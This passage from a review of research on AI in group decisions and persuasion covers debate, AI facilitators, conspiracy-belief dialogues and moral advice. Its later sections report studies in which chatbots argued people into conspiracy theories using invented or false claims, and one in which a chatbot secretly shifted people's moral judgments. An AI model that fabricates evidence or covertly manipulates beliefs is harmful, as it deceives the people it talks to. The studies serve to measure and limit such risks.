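In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that one of the two answers was correct, but in a real decision both options may be wrong. The manager could instead finish only the part of the system that the Leeds office needs, or pay for one more month of work and then look again. If neither debater is assigned to defend these options, she may never consider them, and she might become more confident in the better of two bad choices.

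One remedy is to ask for a list of options before the debate and to allow "neither" as a verdict. Another is to add a debater for each serious option, but then the judge has more arguments to compare and each debater has more opponents to answer. None of these experiments tested either approach with human judges.

### Confidence after a debate

Even when debate improves calibration, people who feel very sure are still wrong more often than they expect. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were overconfident after both formats, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Michael and colleagues found the same overconfidence in 2023 among judges who were 90% to 100% confident.

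Confidence was still useful for deciding which answers to check. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments of people who had read debates on the question they were answering, 61.3% were correct. Among judgments made with confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were correct. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy to just 75.0%, and only 27.6% of the judgments qualified. An organisation could use confidence ratings to review the least confident decisions first. But one in four of the most confident answers was wrong, so it should also check some of those, especially where a mistake would be serious.

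## Facilitators and devil's advocates in groups

People in Carro and colleagues' experiment became more confident but no more accurate when they discussed a debate in small groups. They had all read the same kind of transcript, so they had few new facts to give each other. A group has more to gain from discussion when its members know different things, as hiring panels and medical teams often do. An AI system can join such a group as a facilitator or devil's advocate.

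### Why groups miss what one member knows

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing a new professor. Each candidate has a rating on ten qualities, such as teaching and publications, and the best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three know the ratings on four qualities, and each also knows the ratings on two more that the others have not seen. The table counts the exceptional ratings.

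| Who knows about them | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only Ana | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only Chloe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

Candidate A is the best, but at the start only Ana thinks so. Ben has seen three exceptional ratings for B and only one for A. Chloe has seen three for C and two for A.

If each of them now argues for their favourite, the discussion may make things worse. Ben mentions B's two extra ratings, Chloe mentions C's one, and Ana then counts three exceptional ratings for every candidate. Only Chloe knows about A's fourth exceptional rating, for collaborations, which would break the tie. She prefers C, so she has little reason to mention it.

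Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile and have used it to study groups since Stasser and Titus introduced it in the 1980s. Groups usually do badly. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) explains that people talk more about facts that everyone has than about facts only they have, and tend to mention facts that support the option they already like. Some members say very little, and others agree with an early favourite before the group has looked at the alternatives.

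### Human devil's advocates

Organisations have long tried to prevent early agreement by asking someone to argue against the group. Schwenk pooled the research in 1990 and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that these studies usually compared a devil's advocate with expert advice that nobody challenged. A devil's advocate therefore seems better than a one-sided recommendation, but it may not be the best source of disagreement.

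Sincere disagreement may work better than a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. In one version, nobody knew the advocate's own view. In the other two, people knew that the advocate either agreed or disagreed with the assigned position. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates, even though one of the advocates also believed the assigned position.

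In an earlier study, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. Any aid that argues the other side carries this risk, because people may treat it as practice in defending what they already believe.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. An AI devil's advocate has the same weakness, since people know that its designers told it to object. But Nemeth points out that a single challenge to a unanimous majority makes other people freer to disagree, even when the challenger is wrong. An AI might have this effect without persuading anyone. It could also spare the group some bad feeling. In Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), Nemeth writes that people want the stimulating effects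 of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

### A facilitator that did not know the answer

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave the professor problem to 138 groups of three strangers. Each person chose a candidate alone, discussed the choice in a text chat for at least five minutes, and then voted alone. Members earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

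The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions. Some groups had no AI. In others, each member had a private AI facilitator whose messages only they could see. The rest had one shared facilitator that wrote to the whole group. The AI never saw the candidates' ratings, so it could not recommend anyone. It also did not write a consensus statement for members to approve, as some other systems do. It worked like this:

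1. Every ten seconds, the software checked for new messages.
2. If it found one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a short message of that type.
4. If somebody had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again.

The three interventions had different triggers:

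- **Summary.** The score rose when people were discussing several qualities at once, repeating themselves or asking what they had covered. The AI then listed the ratings that members had mentioned for each candidate.
- **Prompt to a quiet member.** The score rose when someone had not spoken for eight to ten messages, or had given only a general opinion without naming a quality. The AI invited that person to add something.
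- **Devil's advocate.** The score rose when everyone agreed quickly and nobody had objected. The AI named the group's favourite, picked a rival and gave strong reasons for choosing the rival.

A score fell if the AI had recently made the same kind of intervention, or if the discussion had only just begun.

Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the best candidate. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). With the two kinds combined, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

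The instructions for the shared AI facilitator listed which qualities each member had private information about. For example, they identified Chloe as the person to ask about collaborations, but did not include the fact that candidate A was exceptional at them. A facilitator in an ordinary meeting often won't know who holds the missing facts, so organisations may find this result hard to match.

### Better information or more agreement

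A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A. A group could therefore fail by choosing the wrong candidate or by disagreeing, so an AI that only helped people agree would still raise the success rate.

Facilitated groups agreed much more often. The table shows the two kinds of failure separately. Its counts of unanimous groups are calculated from the published odds ratios.

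| Result | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| **Share of unanimous groups that were right** | **65%** | **70%** | **68%** |

When groups agreed, they were right about as often with AI as without it. The main difference is that half of the unaided groups failed to agree, compared with fewer than a fifth of the facilitated ones. If the private facilitator had raised agreement to the level in the table but unanimous groups had still been right only 65% of the time, the success rate would have been about 52%. By this calculation, about 20 of the 24 percentage points of improvement came from more groups agreeing. For the shared facilitator, about 21 points did.

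The AI may have done more than push people into agreeing. Facilitation produced 14 or 15 more unanimous groups, and 11 more groups that were right. If the extra unanimous groups had picked one of the three candidates at random, only about five of them would have been right. But in some of these groups, two members may already have favoured A, and the third only had to go along. Counting individual votes for A would help separate these explanations, because that count does not depend on unanimity.

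Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group had enough information by the end of the discussion to see that A was the best candidate. The next table separates the groups where most members could see this from those where at most one could.

| Who could see that A was best | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three members | 9 of 18 right | 11 of 13 right | 16 of 23 right |
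| One member or nobody | 6 of 28 right | 15 of 33 right | 10 of 23 right |

Groups with the shared facilitator were somewhat better informed. They mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about candidate A, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups, and more of the facilitated groups ended up with two or three well-informed members. But this explains little of the gain in their success rate. If they had been right only as often as equally well-informed groups without AI, their success rate would have been about 36%, three points above the unaided rate.

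Fewer groups were well informed with the private facilitator than without AI, and the increase in private facts shared was small enough to be due to chance. The facilitator's benefit seems to have come entirely from how people used the facts they had. These are rough calculations from small numbers, and the groups that shared more facts may have differed in other ways.

The bottom row of the table is a little worrying because in 25 facilitated groups, all three people voted for the right candidate although at most one of them had enough information to justify that vote. Some may have learned more than the count shows. If Ana says that A is exceptional in three areas without naming them, her colleagues learn something, but the researchers did not count it as sharing specific facts. Others may have gone along with the group.

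The summaries could explain some of the improvement in both versions. The rule was to choose by counting exceptional ratings, and the AI's summaries listed how many each candidate had so far. A group that forgot or miscounted what people had said could correct itself from the list. Most real decisions have no such rule. A hiring panel, for example, has to decide how much teaching matters compared with funding, which it can't do by counting ratings.

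The experiment did not ask people how confident they were, but the votes suggest a possible drawback of facilitation. Half of the unaided groups ended with a split vote, so anyone receiving their recommendation could see that something was unresolved. Facilitated groups split much less often, and slightly more of them agreed on a wrong candidate (11 or 12, compared with 8 unaided groups). With facilitation, an organisation that reviews only split decisions would therefore catch fewer of its mistakes. It could ask members to record their votes and reasons before the discussion, so that early disagreement stays visible.

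The results also leave out 48 groups, about a quarter of those that took part, mostly because at least one member never cast a final vote. If the AI affected which groups finished, these exclusions would bias the comparison.

### Whether the devil's advocate helped

Córdova and colleagues tested the three interventions (summaries, devil's advocate messages and prompts for quiet members) only as a package. Nearly everyone in the facilitated groups saw a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of people with a private facilitator and 76% of people with the shared one. Prompts for quiet members reached 22% and 59%, respectively.

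The AI played devil's advocate when a group agreed quickly, so comparing groups that saw this intervention with groups that did not would be misleading. The groups that agreed quickly may have had an easier time or been more careless. The two kinds of facilitator had the same success rate, although one used the devil's advocate more. This suggests that the devil's advocate was not the main cause of the gain, but only weakly, because the facilitators also differed in other ways.

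A better test would keep the same triggers but, whenever the devil's advocate's score passed 70, send the message only half of the time, at random. Researchers could then compare similar moments in similar discussions with and without the message. They should also count how many groups abandon the right candidate after a challenge, since an AI that does not know the answer will argue against good choices as readily as bad ones.

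### When everyone starts with the same wrong answer

Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The best city scored 6 (advantages minus disadvantages), and the runner-up scored 2. But the researchers gave each member a different set of facts, and each set made the runner-up look best.

Some groups had no help, and others saw one message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either an untrained person or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

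Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did, an increase of 0.61 standard deviations. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of unaided groups. The AI addressed members by name much more often than the human facilitators did, which may be why members contributed more.

Only 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. If the groups had just counted the pros and cons raised in their own discussions, 63% of the AI groups and 60% of the unaided groups would have picked the best city. Their choices were more closely related to facts about the city that everyone had liked at the start. Members of all the groups tended to feel they had done well, although most had chosen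 the wrong city.

Several differences could explain why facilitation helped in one experiment and not in the other:

- In the professor problem, each member started with a different favourite, and one of them was right. In the city problem, all five started with the same wrong favourite, so nobody had a reason to argue for the best city.
- Córdova and colleagues told people exactly how to identify the best candidate. People choosing a city had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered.
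- Córdova's facilitator used a newer model, chose when to intervene and challenged early agreement. The facilitator in the city experiment wrote every 90 seconds and did not argue for any option.
- In the city experiment, members of about 90% of the groups all reported the same decision, and Alsobay and colleagues scored whichever answer the majority gave. Better agreement could hardly have raised the success rate.

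The last difference fits the calculation that most of the gain in the professor problem came from agreement. Testing both facilitators on both problems would show how much each difference matters. How many facts an AI facilitator draws out and how evenly people take part are poor grounds for choosing it, because both can improve without decisions getting any better.

### Speaking up for junior members

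People may also keep quiet because they could lose something by disagreeing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* with 48 people in South Korea, in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The background information led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a more ambitious one.

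Each group made one decision without AI and one with an AI devil's advocate, which posted a counterargument about every eight messages. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
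| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. The changes in how safe participants felt and in their workload could be due to chance, but with only 12 juniors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. One junior said the AI made them feel less alone in having a different opinion, as one would expect from Nemeth's remark about breaking unanimity. One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

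It is less clear that the AI changed any decisions. People described its influence on the outcome as subtle, and one junior thought the group might as well save its energy and do without the AI if the outcome would be the same either way. The tasks also had no correct answer, so a different decision was not necessarily a better one. People were more satisfied with their decisions, but it is not known whether that satisfaction was justified.

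An AI can also pass on objections that people really hold. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a junior member send an objection privately to the AI, which rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. The AI also produces its own counterarguments, so seniors cannot tell whether a particular message came from a colleague. In principle, this protects the person who objected.

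This system did not work as hoped. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the ordinary devil's advocate, using 96 people in 24 groups and the same two tasks. Counterarguments from the AI alone again improved satisfaction. Juniors who could send private objections took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, and found the task more demanding. Across the experiment, final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

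This may be because juniors had to watch seniors dismiss their ideas as a machine's and couldn't defend them openly. If people respond more to dissent they believe is sincere, as Nemeth's research suggests, disguising a colleague's real objection as an AI's also makes it less persuasive. An organisation could instead tell everyone that members may object anonymously, and label those objections as coming from a person. In a small group, though, people may guess who wrote them.

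### Guided reflection before a discussion

An AI can also prepare people before they meet and then leave them to talk. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short neutral summary of a policy and rated how much they agreed with the policy. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

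For the next seven minutes, some people reflected with a chatbot, some wrote answers to reflective questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The questions covered people's main reason for their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue. The chatbot discussed the same topics but adapted to each person. It had instructions to stay neutral and reply in two or three sentences. It could ask how a policy would work in practice or raise one point from the other side. Each group then discussed its policy for ten minutes without AI.

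An AI model scored every relevant message on seven measures, including how well people justified their views, whether they respected counterarguments and whether they looked for common ground. Groups that had reflected with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

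The improvement in the discussion did not come with a larger change in opinions. The table shows movement on the seven-point agreement scale.

| Measure | Chatbot | Reflected alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

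People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier. During the ten-minute group discussion, they changed their opinions less than people who had watched the video, and by the end the total change was about the same in every condition. The direction of change did not differ between conditions either. If the study had stopped after the reflection, the chatbot would have appeared to change people's opinions more than the alternatives did.

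People who had used the chatbot were slightly more certain of their position than people who had watched the video, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion and 0.04 points after it, but either difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the second difference runs from −0.15 to 0.23, so a large effect after the discussion is unlikely. The researchers did not ask about certainty at the start, because the question might have prompted people to reflect. The results therefore can't show whether everyone became more certain during the experiment, but random assignment still makes the comparison between conditions fair.

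Reflecting alone may have made people more aware of gaps in their knowledge than using the chatbot did. People who wrote answers by themselves rated their understanding of the policy 0.30 points lower than people who had watched the video, while chatbot users rated theirs about the same as the video group. About 42% of those who wrote alone admitted to a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of chatbot users, perhaps because the chatbot did not always ask. Admitting a gap did not lead to better discussions, but it could matter to someone deciding whether to look up more facts. However, reflecting alone also left people with slightly more extreme opinions before the discussion than watching the video did.

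The scores for discussion quality should be treated with some caution because Gemma, the Google model that guided people's reflection, also scored their messages. People may have picked up phrases or ways of arguing from Gemma that it then rated highly. Li and colleagues had another Google model, Gemini, score all the messages, and the two models' scores for each group were closely correlated (0.88). Human raters scored a sample of 108 messages, with a correlation of 0.70. These checks make it unlikely that the scores are meaningless, but they don't rule out a small bias towards people who had talked to Gemma. Recalculating the benefit of talking to Gemma from Gemini's scores, or from a larger set of human ratings, would test for that bias directly.

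Even an unbiased score would measure how people argued, not whether they reached a better conclusion, because these policy questions have no correct answers to check against. In the 88 groups that lacked opposing opinions, members' views became more extreme during the discussion whether or not they had used the chatbot to reflect, while groups with opposing opinions showed no reliable change. For an organisation worried about entrenchment, including someone who really disagrees may matter more than how members prepare.

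## Conversations that argue for or against a belief

Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot to stay neutral, and people's opinions moved no further than they would have without it. A chatbot instructed to persuade can change opinions much more. The strongest evidence comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging, so facts would do little to change them.

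### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran two experiments with Americans, using a procedure that later studies have copied:

1. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and the person rated it on a belief slider from 0 to 100. The researchers left out people whose rating was below 50.
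3. The researchers randomly chose who would discuss the theory with the model and who would discuss an unrelated subject with it.
4. For people in the first group, the model received their reasons and their rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.
5. Everyone rated the same statement again. In the first experiment, they also did so ten days and two months later.

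In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among people who discussed something else, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points, or 0.79 standard deviations. Both effects are unusually large for such a short conversation. Two months later, there was no sign that belief had risen again. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original rating, the effect would still have been about 12.7 points.

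Most believers did not change sides, however. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the others. The conversation changed the conclusions of about a quarter of believers and, at most, lowered the confidence of the rest. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to how they saw the world.

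There is little reason to doubt the paper's main finding, though the exact figures may need small changes. In June 2026 *Science*, which published the paper, warned readers about errors in the data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September the researchers added corrected files to their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), where the summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

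### Which part of the conversation matters

People might have changed their beliefs because the AI gave them good evidence. They might also have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, warmed to its politeness, or given in to very long replies. Or describing their belief in detail might have shown them its weak points before the AI replied.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans by changing one feature of the procedure at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 people, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903.

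| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original procedure | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| People rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
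| AI used no facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Original procedure | 14.6 |
| One message from the AI, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing the AI's facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The AI in that version still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A claim from the other versions was that the flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. A person who thinks the landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave has probably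 never heard that.

Facts and arguments affected people's conclusions as well as their confidence. Among people who started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 with the original procedure, compared with 5.7% when facts and arguments were left out.

The other features may still matter a little. Each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points, more than half of the original effect. The comparisons could therefore have missed a few points added by longer replies or a friendlier tone, but a large effect does not depend on these features. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including figures, named sources and logical arguments, so it does not show which of these contributed most to the effect.

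When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even people well below average in trust changed theirs by about 11 points. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on another experiment in which the effect was the same whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. Deference to machines therefore cannot explain most of the change.

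In the second experiment, a single message that answered people's own reasons, without a conversation, had about 79% of the effect of the full exchange, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 101%. Someone who wants to correct a false belief among staff or customers could therefore send each person a careful written reply to their reasons. Humans could write these replies too, if they knew enough about every theory that came up.

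Neither experiment tested a standard list of facts that wasn't tailored to what each person had said. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* suggests that such a list would change beliefs less. People who believed conspiracy theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump talked to an AI for five turns. Their beliefs ended up 0.38 standard deviations weaker than those of people who read a fact sheet or discussed something else. After a second assassination attempt two months later, they were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

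Facts about the first attempt could not have shown what happened in the second. The researchers' analysis of the conversations suggests that the AI also encouraged critical thinking and caution, which people could use again. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging, when there may be few facts to cite.

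PsyPost's *data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis of many earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs. Examining dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism, and offering another explanation of the events also helped.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims in the 2024 experiments true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. An AI that promotes a false theory doesn't have as much good evidence to offer, so it should be less persuasive if people can tell good evidence from bad.

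*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

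In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Average belief began at 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between these two changes could be due to chance. Since these people started near the middle of the scale, a change of this size could easily move them across 50.

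The table gives results for GPT-4o and three newer models. The last column shows how many of the AI's supporting factual claims an automated fact-check rated false when the AI was promoting a theory.

| AI system | Arguing against | Arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
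| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because the model agreed to promote the theory 97% of the time. A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against a theory when the researchers told it to argue for one, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but the other three developers had not done so.

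Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promoting theories by roughly two-thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations, the model stopped promoting the theory, often because presenting accurate facts led it to argue against it instead. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did try to promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. This experiment used a separate, younger group of people, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. But people within that group were randomly assigned, so arguing against theories clearly worked better than arguing for them.

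An AI instructed to be truthful could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. For example, a chatbot could tell someone that a government lied about a past medical experiment and that the same department now runs a vaccine programme. Even if both statements are true and would pass a fact-check, the listener may draw a false conclusion about the vaccine.

#### Corrections and large changes

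At the end of the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have lied. They then had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted each false claim from the first. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

That is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came within minutes, answered the claims the person had just read, and included a notice that the source was unreliable. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get any of these advantages. Judging from the other group, participants also ended up believing the theory about 6 points more than if they had heard only the case against it. The misleading conversation may have had a lingering effect, or people may simply have been tired of the subject by then.

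Very large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard the case against and 7% of people who heard the case for. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds by this much. But part of the gap may come from the slider's limits. A person who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40, and the average starting belief was slightly above the middle. Comparing only people who started close to 50 would show how much of the gap remains.

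In the fourth experiment, people also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than about 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it, a rise that could be due to chance. People may need more certainty to repeat a claim in public than to change their rating of it on a slider. They may also worry about looking foolish, since some became less willing to share even though their private belief had not fallen.

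### Moral advice with and without reasons

An AI has fewer facts to draw on when a question is moral. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people to judge whether it was right to push a man off a bridge in a version of the trolley problem. Participants first read ChatGPT's answer to a question about sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers randomly assigned whether the answer was for or against the sacrifice and whether it included a supporting argument.

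| Advice from ChatGPT | Approved of pushing after advice for it | Approved after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but adding an argument did not make people more likely to follow it. The results were similar when the researchers attributed the same words to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. People did notice the argument, since they rated advice that came with one about 0.7 points more plausible on a scale from 0 to 6.

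Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out of it and find reasons afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed the advice rated it more plausible if they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. On this reading, people who couldn't appeal to the adviser's authority justified following the advice by its quality.

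The effect may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use, because the analysis included only people who correctly recalled the advice and its source, and people who had barely read it were probably less likely to follow it. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show how many people changed their minds.

This finding looks like the opposite of the one in *Just the Facts*, where taking away the reasons removed about two-thirds of the effect, but the two studies used very different kinds of reasons. ChatGPT's argument about the bridge was a few general sentences, most of which a reader could have thought of alone. The conspiracy believers received information that was new to them and addressed their own reasons for believing. They also began with a firm belief, rated at about 80 out of 100, whereas many people have no settled view about pushing a man off a bridge.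 A recommendation without reasons may be enough to sway people who are undecided, but not to change a firm belief.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral persuasion lasts. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. They discussed four other cases with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

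The table shows average ratings for the 47 people who came back after two weeks. Only 26 of them had given a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Avoided moral questions | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

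People became stricter or more lenient, depending on which way the chatbot was meant to move them, and most or all of the change remained two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over that time, but the later ratings did not differ reliably from those given just after the conversation.

This design is especially vulnerable to regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. The comparison cases started near the middle of the scale, so they would show little of this drift. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean, and the stricter group's rise of more than a point looks too large for drift alone. The change towards leniency was only half a point, so it is less certain. Randomly assigning the direction in which the chatbot argued would remove the problem.

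The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. This weakens the claim in the paper's title that the chatbot changed people's values. It may have changed how people used the scale or saw the details of a particular case, without changing what they would do about it.

People found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody noticed the attempt to influence them. But people can notice that someone is arguing for a position and still like them, so a better test would be to ask people what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

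### An AI that knows nothing after 1930

An AI can also change a belief without arguing about it. People tend to think that others used to be kinder and more honest than they are now. Surveys suggest otherwise, since people have rated their contemporaries similarly for many decades. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tried to weaken this belief in moral decline by letting people talk to Talkie, a language model trained only on text published before 1930.

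The 240 participants, from Britain and the United States, first rated how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. The researchers then randomly assigned them to Talkie or a modern model, GPT-5.5. After a short chat, each person played a game predicting how their model would judge certain behaviour and why. In one item, a married woman takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. People had three guesses and received a score after each, so they gradually learned the model's views.

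People rated morality today and 100 years ago on a seven-point scale, with a negative gap meaning decline. Neither model had instructions to persuade anyone that morality had not declined, yet the average gap among people who used Talkie went from −0.80 to 0.07. Among those who used the modern model, it went from −0.61 to −0.54. Ratings of today stayed about the same, but Talkie users rated the past lower than before.

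Unlike in most slider studies, participants in this one were also asked directly for a conclusion. The share who said people value morality less today than 100 years ago fell from 61% to 41% with Talkie, and from 54% to 50% with the modern model. Many participants therefore changed their answer, not just their estimate of how large the decline was.

It is less clear that they had good grounds for it. Talkie's disapproval of a working wife shows how attitudes to women have changed, but is weak evidence about whether people in 1930 were kind or honest. The researchers also chose the 12 items in the game from about 420, favouring moral questions that would make sense in both periods. Questions about helping neighbours, for example, might have made the past look better. Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell more with Talkie than with the modern model, although Talkie contains no information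 about that period. Some people may have sensibly concluded that they were too nostalgic in general. Others may have lowered all their ratings of the past because the experiment seemed to be about the past's faults.

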